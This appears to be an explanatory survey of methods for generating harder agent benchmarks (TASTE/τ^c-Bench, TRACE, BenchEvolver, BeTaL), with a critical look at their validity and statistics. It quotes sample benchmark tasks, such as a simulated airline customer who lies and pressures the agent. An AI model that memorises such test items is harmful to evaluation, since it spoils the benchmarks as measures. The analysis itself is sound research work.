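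Scores fell by 0.96 points where a tool was added, 0.90 where tools were combined, and 0.81 where a tool's description was rewritten, but changed little where tools or parameters were removed. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model chose which operator to use on which server, and the servers that gained tools may have differed from those that lost them.

A small edit to a tool description can change an agent's behaviour. In one case, a user wanted morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, the agent searched by city name, found all the trains and got full marks. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, and the agent then looked up one code for each city, searched only between those two stations, and scored 5. It should have noticed that a large city has several stations, but it had also followed the documentation. A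 benchmark that counts this as a harder task is partly measuring the quality of the description.

Adapting to new tools is still worth measuring. Liu and colleagues examined the release histories of 515 servers and found that the latest versions had changed or dropped 54.6% of the original tools. But a lower score after a tool edit doesn't have to mean that the new tools are harder to use. The team kept only tasks that worked in trial runs with the original tools, so the tasks may suit those versions best. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with real older versions of some servers, compared with 7.56 with the current versions. Since scores fell whether the tools were newer or older than the ones the tasks came from, part of the drop may be due to a poor fit between tasks and tools.

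Adding tools doesn't always lower an agent's scores, but it did in one study. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) released tools in stages, starting with the most commonly needed, and re-ran earlier tasks as the set grew. The agent never lost access to a tool it needed, but by the last stage an average of 89% of the available tools were irrelevant to any given task. Scores on earlier tasks fell, but it is unclear by how much, because an overview figure gives 12.1% and a summary table gives a maximum of 5.3%.

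In another comparison, an agent using GPT-5 did better with more tools. It passed 26.0% of 454 office and business tasks when it had only the tools marked as necessary for each task, and 30.2% when it had the full set. Some of the tools not marked as necessary were probably useful. With the full set, the agent used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). On a second set of tasks, Ke and colleagues found a gain from 11.6% to 12.2%, which is small enough to be noise.

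Giving Ana's agent fifty more tools could therefore make her task harder, easier or just more expensive to run. The only way to find out is to run the same request with and without the extra tools. If a variant changes both the tools and the request, you can't tell from its score which change mattered.

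## Building harder tasks from sequences of tool calls

TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), a method from Keren and colleagues, first chooses a sequence of tool names, such as "read the reservation, search direct flights, change the flights". A language model then invents a customer who would need those calls. Most people who write agent tasks do the reverse, starting with a story about a customer and then working out which tool calls it needs. Keren and colleagues object that tasks written this way cover only the combinations the writer thinks of. The fifty original airline tasks contain only 30 different tool sequences.

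τ^c-Bench, built with TASTE, is a harder counterpart to τ²-Bench. It has the same three domains and the same number of tasks in each: airline (50), retail (114) and telecom (114). TASTE generates an easy version of each task before the hard one, which allows an unusually well-controlled comparison of the two versions.

### Sampling plausible sequences

A random sequence of tools rarely makes sense. A language-model judge accepted only 6.7% of randomly drawn sequences of airline tools as ones that a realistic conversation could need. A typical fault is changing a reservation after cancelling it.

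TASTE learns from such faults with a trigram model, in which the probability of the next tool depends on the two tools before it (the context). The model keeps two tables of counts. C⁺ records how often each tool followed each context in sequences that the judge accepted, and C⁻ records the same for rejected sequences. Each table gives a smoothed score:

S±(t | context) = (C±(context, t) + λ₀) / (C±(context, all tools) + Nλ₀)

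The two scores together give the probability of choosing tool t:

P(t | context) ∝ [ S⁺(t | context) / S⁻(t | context)^λ ]^T(k)

N is the number of tools, λ₀ = 0.1 keeps every score above zero, λ = 1 sets the weight of the rejected sequences, and T(k) is an exponent that changes with the number of attempts k.

Here is a made-up count for a domain with ten tools, where the agent has just read a reservation and cancelled it:

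| Next tool | C⁺ | C⁻ | S⁺ | S⁻ | S⁺ / S⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a compensation certificate | 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Read another reservation | 5 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.43 |
| Change the flights | 0 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.016 |
| Each of the other seven tools | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

With an exponent of 1, the model sends a certificate 28% of the time, tries each untested tool about 8% of the time and almost never changes the flights. The accepted sequences alone couldn't produce this pattern, because changing the flights has the same S⁺ as each of the seven untested tools, and only the second table shows that it failed while they haven't been tried.

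The exponent starts at 3 and decays towards 1. Keren and colleagues call it a temperature, but here a higher value makes sampling less random. At an exponent of 3, the certificate's share in the example rises to 71%.

Training starts from the tool sequences of the original tasks and runs for 3,000 attempts. In each attempt, the model proposes a sequence and the judge (Gemini-3-Flash) accepts or rejects it. When the judge rejects a sequence, it also identifies the calls at fault. Only the triples ending in those calls go into C⁻, so one bad call doesn't count against the rest of the sequence.

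The judge accepted 16.7% of airline sequences when the sampler used counts from the original tasks without training, and 86.7% after training. Learning from rejected sequences added 10 percentage points to the acceptance rate after 400 attempts and 20 after 800. The samples may have been small, since 16.7% and 86.7% are what 5 and 26 acceptances out of 30 would give. The rates also measure agreement with a judge instructed to lean towards acceptance, and the sampler had learned from that kind of judge. A high rate shows that the sampler wastes few attempts, which is what this stage needs, but turning a plausible list of tool names into a valid task takes much more work.

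A simpler option is to ask a strong model for sequences. TASTE compared 100 airline sequences from its trained sampler with 100 from GPT-6 Luna, matched for length. The sampler's set had 68 distinct sequences to Luna's 56 and repeated far fewer short runs of tools, although Luna used individual tools slightly more evenly. Nobody checked either set for plausibility, so it's unclear how much the trigram model improves on a good prompt.

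A trigram model also predicts each call from only the previous two. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) builds a task by following a path through a graph that shows which functions supply inputs to others. It makes longer tasks by joining two paths that share a function. This respects long-range dependencies, but a connected path may still not match any request a customer would make, so a separate evaluator has to judge the resulting story.

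### Choosing which sequences to use

TASTE draws 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls from the trained model and has to choose 50 or 114 that differ from one another. It measures difference by edit distance, the cheapest way to turn one sequence into another by inserting, deleting and replacing tools. The costs are:

- 0.33 to replace a tool with one of the same type (read or write) whose name starts with the same word, such as a direct-flight search with a one-stop search;
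- 0.66 to replace a tool with another of the same type;
- 1 to replace a read with a write or the reverse, or to insert or delete a tool.

In sequence A, for example, an agent reads a reservation, searches direct flights and changes the flights. Sequence B is the same, except that the agent searches one-stop flights and adds a bag at the end. In sequence C, the agent reads the reservation, cancels it and sends a certificate. If every edit counts as 1, B and C are both at distance 2 from A. The weighted distances are 1.33 for B and 1.66 for C, which fits because A and B both involve changing a trip.

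The K-medoids algorithm then splits the pool into one cluster for each task the benchmark needs. From each cluster it keeps the medoid, the sequence with the smallest total distance to the other members. If the judge rejects a medoid, the next closest member takes its place.

All fifty airline tasks in τ^c-Bench have different tool sequences, and the number of distinct pairs of consecutive tools rises from 20 to 133. Some of this increase comes from length alone, since the average airline reference solution grew from 2.84 calls to 11.36. But the share of short tool runs that are distinct also rose, from 0.37 to 0.78, and longer sequences would normally lower that share, so the new tasks do exercise more combinations. Customers may not need those combinations, because a medoid is typical of what the sampler produces, not of what people ask an airline for.

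### Writing a task that is meant to be easy

For each chosen sequence, one call to a language model generates the customer, the arguments of every tool call and a detailed instruction for the user simulator. A second call creates the database records. Keren and colleagues call the result a base task and make it as unambiguous as they can, so that they can find any faults before they add difficulty.

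In one base task, the customer is Liam Cohen, a Gold member with two reservations. He gives both reservation numbers, asks to move a delayed flight to 5 June, and names the two connecting flights he wants. He asks for a list of the airports the airline serves, adds two bags to his other reservation, looks for flights on a third route, and requests a $50 certificate for the delay. He waits for the agent to finish each request before making the next.

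The request for the list of airports is there only because the sequence contained that call. A retail customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. Choosing the calls first leads to requests like these. They also make the tasks look more demanding than they are to pass, since only three of the ten calls in Liam's reference solution change the database, and the verifier ignores the other seven. But agents make most of these calls in practice. The shortest successful runs averaged 10.64 calls on the new airline tasks, compared with 4.68 on the old ones.

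Next, four rule-based checks confirm that every argument has a value, that the records exist and have the right format, and that the reference solution runs without errors. A language model then looks for conflicts with the policy. These checks can't establish whether the customer's instruction contains enough information to reach the right final state, so the last check is a trial run.

### The trial run with hints

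TASTE checks that each task is valid by giving an agent the reference calls in shuffled order, with some arguments missing. The agent has to recover the order and the missing values from the conversation and the database. A trial without help would reject valid tasks that are simply difficult, while an agent given the whole reference solution could copy the calls without listening to the customer. If the agent reaches the right final state, the task passes. Otherwise a language model tries to repair the task, and after repeated failures TASTE moves to another sequence from the same cluster.

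The missing-argument setting removes 30% of each call's arguments, rounded up to a whole number. Ana's flight change has four arguments (the reservation, the cabin, the flights and the payment method), so the agent would lose two of them.

To test the check, the team used τ²-Bench tasks whose validity they could infer from the later corrected version. They counted a task as valid if the correction had left it alone and invalid if it had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instruction. This gave 50 airline tasks (8 invalid) and 86 retail tasks (9 invalid).

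| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of passing tasks that are valid) | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Recall (share of valid tasks that pass) | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The team overstates its result in concluding that a task that passes is almost certainly valid. Most of the test tasks were valid, so a check that passed everything would have had a precision of 0.84 in the airline domain and 0.90 in retail. The retail figures imply that about 2 of the 9 invalid retail tasks passed. If half of a generator's new tasks were broken and the check performed as it did on the two domains combined, roughly one passing task in eight would be broken. The rule-based checks should remove many broken tasks beforehand, but the repair loop gives a faulty task several chances to pass. With only 17 invalid tasks in the test, the true error rate could be much higher or lower.

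The hints can also hide the most important kind of fault, which is a task that lacks information the agent needs. In the version of Ana's task where she has two cards and her instruction mentions neither, the agent learns from the hint to use the Visa if the hint keeps the payment method, and the task passes. An agent under evaluation gets no hint and has to guess. A successful hinted run therefore shows that the right final state is reachable, but not that the customer and the database supply everything needed to find it. Anyone reusing the method could address this by always removing from the hints the arguments that only the customer can supply, such as a choice between two cards.

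The lower recall does less damage because rejecting a good task mainly wastes money, though it may also bias the benchmark towards tasks that suit Gemini-3-Flash, the model that makes the trial runs. Keren and colleagues also read the 15 finished tasks that no evaluated agent had solved and found all of them valid.

### Three calls that make it harder

Once a base task passes, Gemini-3-Pro turns it into an evolved task in three calls:

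1. It examines each write in the reference solution and plans how the customer could lead the agent into a mistake there.
2. It creates decoy records, which resemble the right ones but have a disqualifying detail, and adds them to the database.
3. It rewrites the customer's instruction to carry out the plan.

The plan draws on a list of seven tactics. The customer can demand something the policy forbids, give wrong values, lie about a recorded fact, describe a decoy, keep pushing after a refusal, withhold information or ask for an extra action that isn't allowed. The reference solution must stay the same, including its tool-call arguments, and the customer must eventually give in if the agent holds to the right answer.

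In the evolved version of his task, Liam no longer volunteers his reservation numbers. He has bookings to two New York-area airports, and the agent has to change the right one. He insists on paying with a MasterCard that isn't in his profile, says he is a Platinum member and demands $150 because three people were delayed. The agent still has to make the same three database changes.

The evolved task then goes through the policy review and another hinted run. If it keeps failing, TASTE tries a milder rewrite without decoys. If that also fails, TASTE keeps the base task. Some tasks in the final benchmark may therefore be identical to their base versions or barely harder.

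Liam's example also shows how a rewrite can damage a task. The base instruction names the two flights he wants, while the evolved one asks only for a one-stop flight through Chicago on 5 June. If the database contained two such connections, both would satisfy him, but the verifier would accept only one. A hinted run might not reveal this problem because the hints could include the flight numbers.

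### Base tasks against evolved tasks

The team ran two agents on both versions of the airline and retail tasks, with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer. Success rates were 36–55% lower on tasks that Gemini-3 evolved, and 16–37% lower on tasks that GPT-5.2 evolved. The team chose Gemini-3 for the final benchmark because its tasks were harder.

This is better evidence of added difficulty than the larger comparison between τ²-Bench and τ^c-Bench, which differ in their requests, databases and solution lengths as well as in the customer's behaviour. A base task and its evolved version require the same database changes and use the same agent, harness, verifier, metric and model to play the customer. Only the decoys and the customer's instruction differ, so the fall can't come from longer solutions or a different scoring rule.

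TASTE also requires both versions of a task to pass a hinted run, which selects for success, and it doesn't use the evaluated agents' failures to decide which evolved tasks to keep. The fall in scores therefore doesn't come from collecting unlucky failures. Scores did inform the choice of Gemini-3 over GPT-5.2, but that was one decision about a whole set of tasks.

The base and evolved tasks aren't perfectly matched, because only the reference solution stays fixed. In the retail example, the evolved customer no longer asks for several of the look-ups in the base version. Since look-ups don't affect the score, this probably makes the evolved task slightly easier, if it matters at all. A bigger limitation is that TASTE adds the decoys and the difficult customer together. Running two more versions, one with only the decoys and one with only the new customer instruction, would show how much each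 contributes.

The user simulator may also fail to play the harder role properly. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models play the customer for the same GPT-5.5 agent across 375 tasks, and checked whether each followed its instructions. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which barely changed the pass rate but saved the agent about one tool call when it succeeded. Abandoning the goal or stopping too early was rarer, but lowered the pass rate by 51.5 points on average. An evolved task depends on a customer who withholds details, resists for a while and then gives way. If the simulator reveals the details early, the added difficulty disappears, and if it never gives way, a good agent fails.

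Keren and colleagues also report that structural difficulty lowers scores. Long tasks scored 13 to 20 percentage points below short ones, and tasks with a high share of writes scored 16 to 31 points below those with a low share. The direction of the effect is plausible and agrees with the early τ-bench result on writes. But the prompt for the evolution step specifies at least one trick per write and more tricks in longer tasks, so the customers in these tasks are also more difficult. Comparing long and short base tasks, which have no tricks yet, would separate the effect of structure from that of the tricks.

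### Costs and a test without a customer

The first two stages cost about $10 per domain, and writing, hardening and checking each task cost about $2.50. Generating all 278 tasks cost $725, and running them on the chosen agents cost another $520. At these prices, a team could afford to run the base tasks alongside the evolved ones.

The team also adapted the method to AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that calls the interfaces of simulated apps. They took sequences of calls from 147 existing solutions, had GPT-5.4 turn 50 new sequences into base tasks, and then hardened those. Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as targets for the hardening, while the two DeepSeek models did not. Each model had one run per task, and the figures are percentages of tasks completed:

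| Model | 24 original tasks | 50 base tasks | 50 hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (target) | 87.5 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (target) | 75.0 | 84 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84 | 54 |

The two target models' scores fell by 30 and 34 points, and the other two models' scores fell by 24 and 30. Most of the added difficulty therefore carried over to models that weren't used to guide the hardening, and their slightly smaller drops could easily be noise.

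But the hardened tasks barely separate the models. Their scores are all within 10 points of one another, which is five tasks in a single run, and DeepSeek-3.1 now scores between the two targets. On the original tasks, it scored more than 30 points below every other model, though that was on only 24 tasks.

### One model in several roles

In τ^c-Bench, Gemini-3-Flash judges the sequences, writes the base tasks and makes the hinted runs. It also simulates the customer in half of the evaluation setups and is one of the agents being tested. The larger Gemini-3-Pro writes the harder versions.

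Models can gain from this kind of overlap. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models generated translation tests and graded the answers, and each model came first on its own benchmark. Part of the advantage came from the test texts, which reflected the style of the model that wrote them. *Silencer* (2025) likewise treats the bias from self-written tests as separate from a judge's preference for its own answers.

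TASTE avoids one source of bias by basing its final score on the database rather than a model's opinion. It is less clear whether the remaining overlap helps Gemini-3-Flash. With itself as the customer, Gemini-3-Flash trails other agents in all three domains, and its airline score is 53% lower than on the original tasks, compared with 11% lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, it has the best airline score, although the team didn't run Claude in that setup. Gemini-3-Pro may write tasks that suit its own family, or it may be good at finding tricks that work on that family. Generating a second set of tasks using only another company's models, then running the same agents on both sets, would help distinguish these possibilities.

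An easier precaution is to score some models whose results aren't used to develop the tasks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) does this for a research agent that writes benchmarks and improves them in a loop. The agent never sees these models' results, so it can't tune the tasks to their weaknesses.

### Is an evasive customer a fair test?

The original user simulators were probably too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, reaching up to 77.8%. People wrote shorter messages, gave fewer details at once and were less polite than the simulators. So a simulated customer who gives a reservation number only when asked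 is more realistic.

Inventing a credit card or a membership level is different, because the evolution prompt tells the model to write a customer who actively tries to trick the agent. Some real customers lie, but the people in this study were acting out ordinary instructions, so the study doesn't measure how often. Prompting for realism can also make a simulator less realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

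Simulated customers may also make agents score too low on challenging tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on challenging tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. If the result for challenging tasks holds for τ^c-Bench, agents would do better with real customers than their scores suggest.

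*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes gentler ways to make a customer difficult. Its simulated customers ask for unavailable services, wander off topic, become impatient or send incomplete messages, but they still provide all the information the task needs. This makes it easier to attribute a failure to the agent. Leading agents did significantly worse with these customers on both τ-bench and an older dialogue benchmark.

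Checking a customer's claims and refusing improper requests are part of a service agent's job, so an agent that gives Liam $150 without looking up his booking should fail. But that failure doesn't show that it can't plan a long series of changes. The base task tests this planning with a helpful customer, so an agent that passes it but fails the evolved version probably has trouble with the decoys or the pressure. An agent that fails both may have trouble with the planning or with these added difficulties, so the benchmark should publish the two scores separately.

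## Building harder tasks from solution paths, reference programs and adjustable parameters

TASTE chooses tool names first and checks later whether the calls work together. Three other methods start with something that already works. TRACE starts with a path that an agent has followed to an answer, BenchEvolver with a working program, and BeTaL with software that generates tasks.

### TRACE: find the answer, then write the question

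Guo and colleagues tested TRACE on GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions that require web browsing, reading files and calculation. Each question has a short stored answer and a difficulty level from 1 to 3. One language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, plays three roles:

1. The proposer explores around a seed task with the same tools an agent would have, and suggests ways to make it harder.
2. The executor follows the original solution path and branches off where a suggestion fits. It records every piece of code it runs and every output. Once it has a new answer, it writes a question that the recorded path solves.
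3. The validator reruns each step and checks that the output supports what the executor recorded. It also judges whether the question is complete, the answer is unique and the task is harder than the original.

One seed task asks which writer Merriam-Webster quoted in its Word of the Day entry for 27 June 2022. The entry was for "jingoism", and the same page explains that the word arose during a nineteenth-century war. The harder version asks for the "primary treaty that officially and finally concluded this war", so the agent has to identify the war and then research how it ended.

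A successful replay confirms that the pages and programs still produce the recorded outputs, but not that the question has only one answer. In this example, the Russo-Turkish War ended with the Treaty of San Stefano in March 1878, and the Treaty of Berlin revised that settlement four months later. "Finally" points to Berlin, but a careful agent could defend San Stefano, and the verifier accepts only one of them. The validator is supposed to catch such problems, but it is the same model that wrote the question, so it may well read the question in the same way.

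The validator can also be wrong about difficulty. In one GAIA puzzle, three balls at a time sit on a platform while random pistons eject some and discard others. The player must pick which of 100 balls has the best chance of being ejected. The answer is the third ball, with a chance of 17/27. In the new version, the balls carry Fibonacci numbers, the player scores the number on an ejected ball, and only the first three balls (1, 1 and 2) are available. Guo and colleagues present this as harder because the player must weigh a ball's value against its chance of ejection. But the third ball has both the highest value and the best chance, so there is no trade-off. The new task is easier because it has only two possible answers instead of 100.

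TRACE also filters new questions by having an agent try each one without seeing the recorded path. If the agent reliably succeeds, TRACE treats the question as too easy and rejects it or sends it back for another attempt. The filter removed 42 tasks per round. It sets a minimum difficulty, but it also removes the tasks with the best evidence that they can be solved and keeps any that are broken. If 10 of 115 candidates were broken, removing 42 sound ones would raise the broken share from 9% to 14%.

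The table gives pass^1 in per cent for the original tasks, round 1 and round 2, in that order.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 57 → 25 → 16 | 47 → 28 → 14 | 19 → 20 → 38 | 45 → 26 → 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51 → 20 → 20 | 42 → 28 → 22 | 23 → 20 → 0 | 42 → 25 → 19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47 → 20 → 4 | 23 → 16 → 19 | 12 → 0 → 13 | 29 → 15 → 13 |
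| Kimi K2 | 38 → 25 → 8 | 23 → 19 → 25 | 8 → 10 → 13 | 25 → 19 → 17 |
| Number of tasks | 53 → 20 → 25 | 86 → 43 → 36 | 26 → 10 → 8 | 165 → 73 → 69 |

Guo and colleagues give the sizes of the two rounds as 123 and 73 tasks, but their percentages match only the counts in the table. These small counts matter at Level 3, where GPT-5-Mini's apparent improvement to 38% comes from solving three of eight tasks.

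All four models did worse on the new tasks than on the originals, mostly because their Level 1 scores fell. The evidence that round 2 is harder than round 1 is much weaker. Overall scores fell by 2 to 9 points between the rounds, each with a standard error of 6 or 7 points. Round 2 also has more Level 1 tasks than round 1, so the two rounds' scores don't cover the same set of tasks.

The new tasks separate the models less well than the original tasks did. Overall scores spanned 20 points on the original tasks, while in round 2 the best model solved 13 tasks and the worst solved 9. The four models were already failing more than half of GAIA in this harness, so they didn't need a harder version, although the best agents on GAIA's public leaderboard had scored above 84%.

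None of the four models did the exploring, so their scores don't reflect any advantage from having written the tasks. But they also don't show whether the tasks are hard for Qwen3-Coder-480B itself. Guo and colleagues did test a closely related model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, in a smaller experiment on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its average accuracy fell from 94% to 72% after four rounds. The other two models fell by 17 and 20 points, but both are also built on Qwen models, so the experiment is weak evidence about other model families.

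Part of the drop on GAIA may come from a change in subject matter. One seed task asks for the volume of a fish bag in a paper about feeding a dragon. Its round 2 version asks how much fish would fit in metal containers made as efficiently as possible from five square metres of sheet. The agent still has to find the paper, but now it also needs calculus. Guo and colleagues see such shifts as a strength, and they do produce inventive tasks, but in a benchmark meant to measure web research, failures at calculus are a difficulty artefact. The conference version of the paper, *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, links to the code and data, so anyone reusing the tasks can check for such shifts first.

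### BenchEvolver: change the program before the problem

*BenchEvolver* (2026) takes a similar approach to programming problems. A language model first rewrites a seed task's reference program to solve a harder problem that the old algorithm can't handle. It then runs the new program to get example outputs and writes the problem statement from the code. Finally, it writes a generator for test inputs of various sizes, and the new program supplies the expected outputs.

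A seed task called Copy Arrays gives a list of numbers and an allowed range for each position. It asks how many lists have the same differences between neighbours as the original and stay within the ranges. Every such list is the original plus a constant, so the solver only has to count the constants that keep every number within its range. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with ranges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the constant can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2.

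The harder version replaces differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. The acceptable values no longer form an unbroken range. For example, x XOR 2 lies between 1 and 4 when x is 0, 1, 3 or 6. The old method fails, and the solver needs a different algorithm that works through the binary digits, although the problem statement is about as long as before.

Before measuring difficulty, the system compares answers from three sources: the reference program, a slow exhaustive-search program that a model writes from the problem statement alone, and a model's own predictions for the public examples, also based only on the statement. If they disagree, a model gets up to three attempts to repair the task. The slow program then checks the hidden tests too, but it can't finish the largest ones, and a timeout doesn't count as a disagreement. Only the reference program determines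 the expected answers for those tests, which are often what makes the problem hard.

Exhaustive search rarely works for SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, so BenchEvolver has a model try to solve each new task three times from its statement. It accepts the task if the best attempt passes at least half of the tests. This can reveal missing information, but BenchEvolver acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee the science is right.

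The system then measures difficulty as failure by the target panel:

pass rate = successful attempts / (J × K)

In most of the experiments, J = 2 models each made K = 4 attempts, for a total of eight attempts per task. An attempt succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test. BenchEvolver converts the pass rate to a difficulty level and keeps a variant only if it is at least one level above the original seed and no easier than its parent variant. A language model also rejects variants that are hard for artificial reasons, such as a misleading input format. Each accepted variant becomes the starting point for the next.

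### Why the generator can be as weak as the panel

BenchEvolver can still work at the frontier because its generator doesn't have to be stronger than the models under test. Writing a task this way is easier than solving it. The generator picks an algorithm it knows and builds a problem around it, while a solver sees only the problem and must work out which algorithm fits. Running the reference program provides the expected outputs, so nobody has to solve the finished problem to get them. The exhaustive search can be slow as long as it is correct. The generator doesn't need to predict which tasks are hard, because the panel's results show that. It gets up to ten tries per seed, and a failed try wastes only time.

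The generator still has to write a correct reference program, so the method can't produce problems that are beyond the generator altogether.

With GPT-5.4-mini as both the generator and one of the two panel models, 45 of 65 seed tasks produced at least one accepted variant, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, judged 97.7% of the variants valid. When GPT-5.4-mini instead wrote the problem statement before the solution, only 29 seeds produced an accepted variant, and 79.3% of the variants were judged valid. This supports starting with the solution, though the validity figures depend on one model's judgement. With other generators and on SciCode, validity ranged from 88.9% to 98.2%, so up to about one accepted task in nine may be faulty.

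*BenchEvolver* also reports that generators do worse on their own variants than on the seeds. When the generator is on the panel, this is partly a result of the acceptance rule, which requires the panel to fail more often. Scores from models outside the panel are better evidence that the variants are harder. Gemini-3.1-Pro generated 55 variants from 43 hard seed tasks, with itself and GPT-5.4 as the panel. The panel's average score fell by 42 points, and the average for six other models fell by 41. GPT-5.5, which beat the generator on both sets, fell from 97% to 62%. The gap between the best and worst models widened from 23 to 41 points, so these variants separate models much better than TRACE's. A 600-second limit on each model call may have exaggerated the drop if some models ran out of time on the longer problems.

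Six expert competitive programmers, who rated seeds and variants without knowing which was which, also found the variants harder. Their median difficulty estimate rose from 1125 for the seeds to 2100 for the variants on the rating scale of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Average clarity rose from 4.45 to 4.83 out of 5, so vague wording is unlikely to explain the added difficulty. These ratings are the strongest evidence for any of the three methods, because they don't depend on which tasks the models happened to fail.

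### What carries over to tool use

The same order of work suits Ana's task. The generator could start with the call that changes her flight, add a second call for two bags, and make the bags depend on the total price. Running both calls would produce the correct final database, and a model would write Ana's request only after that. Unlike TASTE's lists of tool names, this solution includes every call's arguments from the start.

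A version of the exhaustive search could also be used here, with a short program listing every combination of flight, bags and payment card that satisfies Ana's written conditions. If there is more than one, the verifier may reject a correct answer. This works for choices in a database, but it can't check whether the user simulator will reveal the conditions when the agent asks.

*ToolSpace* (2026) applies the solution-first order to agent tasks. Its software builds a graph of tools that share data, picks longer paths through it than the original benchmark's tasks required, and then writes tasks and verifiers to match those paths. After a replay, three experts with doctoral-level training reviewed each task, and at least two had to approve it. One result is a 98-task extension of the banking tasks in τ³-Bench, a later version of τ-bench. Average tool calls per task rose from 23.1–32.2 to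 27.3–36.3, depending on the model.

The paper takes this as full confirmation that the added difficulty comes from longer and more frequent tool use. But agents also make more calls when they are not making progress, so the count alone can't establish the cause. Comparing the lengths of the reference solutions would help.

A generator of tool-use tasks also doesn't need a stronger model if it has better access than the agent. In *E-Bench* (2026), the generator can see information that the agent has to discover and has computing tools that the agent lacks, so it can calculate an answer directly while the agent has to make a series of ordinary tool calls. Some of this difficulty may therefore come from the harness. *E-Bench* notes that the tasks become easier when the agent has the same tools, so a model with a code interpreter would effectively be taking a different test from a model without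 one.

Failures are harder to interpret in a conversation, where eight failed attempts could result from the user simulator repeatedly omitting the Visa card rather than from the task's difficulty. An automated process for making benchmarks harder that used BenchEvolver's acceptance rule would keep that task.

### BeTaL: tune the generator's settings

BeTaL, from Dsouza and colleagues, doesn't rewrite individual tasks. Someone first writes a generator with adjustable settings, and a language model (the designer) then tunes those settings until another model gets close to a chosen score. For the τ-bench airline tasks, the settings include:

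- one to six actions;
- one to three passengers and up to three bags;
- the cheapest flight, the earliest arrival or both as goals;
- direct or connecting flights, one way or return;
- economy or business class, with or without insurance.

The designer reads a description of these settings and the target score, and proposes values. The generator produces 30 tasks with reference solutions, and o4-mini attempts them. The software calculates the gap:

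gap = |observed pass^1 − target pass^1|

The designer then receives its earlier settings and the scores they produced, and proposes new settings. After ten steps, BeTaL keeps the settings with the smallest gap and generates 50 new tasks for the final evaluation. Dsouza and colleagues repeated this for target scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

In one search, the designer was Claude Opus 4.1 and the goal was for o4-mini to fail 75% of the tasks. The failure rate had been 70% with four actions, two passengers and two bags, and also 70% with five actions, two passengers and three bags. Opus therefore proposed four actions, two passengers and three bags, reasoning that a setting between the two might raise the rate slightly. This reasoning is odd because both settings had given the same result. The 5-point gap to the target was also smaller than the noise, since a failure rate measured on 30 tasks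 has a standard error of about 8 points.

Dsouza and colleagues report average deviations of 5.3% to 13.2% from the target, in percentage points. That range covers three kinds of task with GPT-5 as the designer: 5.3 for spatial reasoning, 9.0 for arithmetic and 13.2 for the airline. The airline result also depends on the designer:

| Designer | Smallest gap during the search | Gap on the final 50 tasks |
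|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 5.3 | 13.2 |

The final gaps are larger partly because the search picks the best of ten noisy results. The final measurements are noisy too. With 50 tasks, even perfect settings would miss these four targets by about 4.7 points on average, and Opus came fairly close to that.

The feedback loop may help less than the paper suggests. BeTaL had the smallest final airline gap with each designer, but Opus reached a gap of 10.0 without feedback, by making several proposals and testing each on o4-mini. That result had a margin of error of 12.4 points, so the 2.3-point difference from BeTaL proves little. Using a language model seems to help, since random search with a memory of good settings had a gap of 21.3.

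### What a target score can hide

BeTaL relies on the generator to produce valid tasks, but its published airline example contains a mistake. The customer asks for flights from New York to Detroit on 25 May, while the reference solution searches from Phoenix to Dallas on 18 May. A note tells the agent to follow the customer's request. τ-bench doesn't score searches, but the same mistake in a booking would make every correct agent fail. The task also asks for the cheapest eligible itinerary but lists only one, so this setting gives the agent nothing to decide.

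The loop can't distinguish such faults from difficulty, because it rewards any settings that bring the score close to the target. In the arithmetic tasks, the agent has to find the operations that turn one number into another. After o4-mini scored 100%, Grok 4 proposed squaring a number eight times, which gives results of about 411 digits. This might lower the score, but it tests whether the agent can handle huge numbers more than whether it can find the right operations.

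Dsouza and colleagues found that airline tasks tuned on o4-mini produced similar scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they take as strong evidence that the tasks test general abilities. But broken tasks would also affect all three models, and similar scores don't help rank the models.

The settings also limit how hard or easy the tasks can get. BeTaL's largest airline gaps came at the 90% target, which suggests that even the simplest settings were often too hard for o4-mini. A stronger model could pass nearly everything even at the hardest settings of six actions, three passengers and three bags. Someone would then have to extend the generator.

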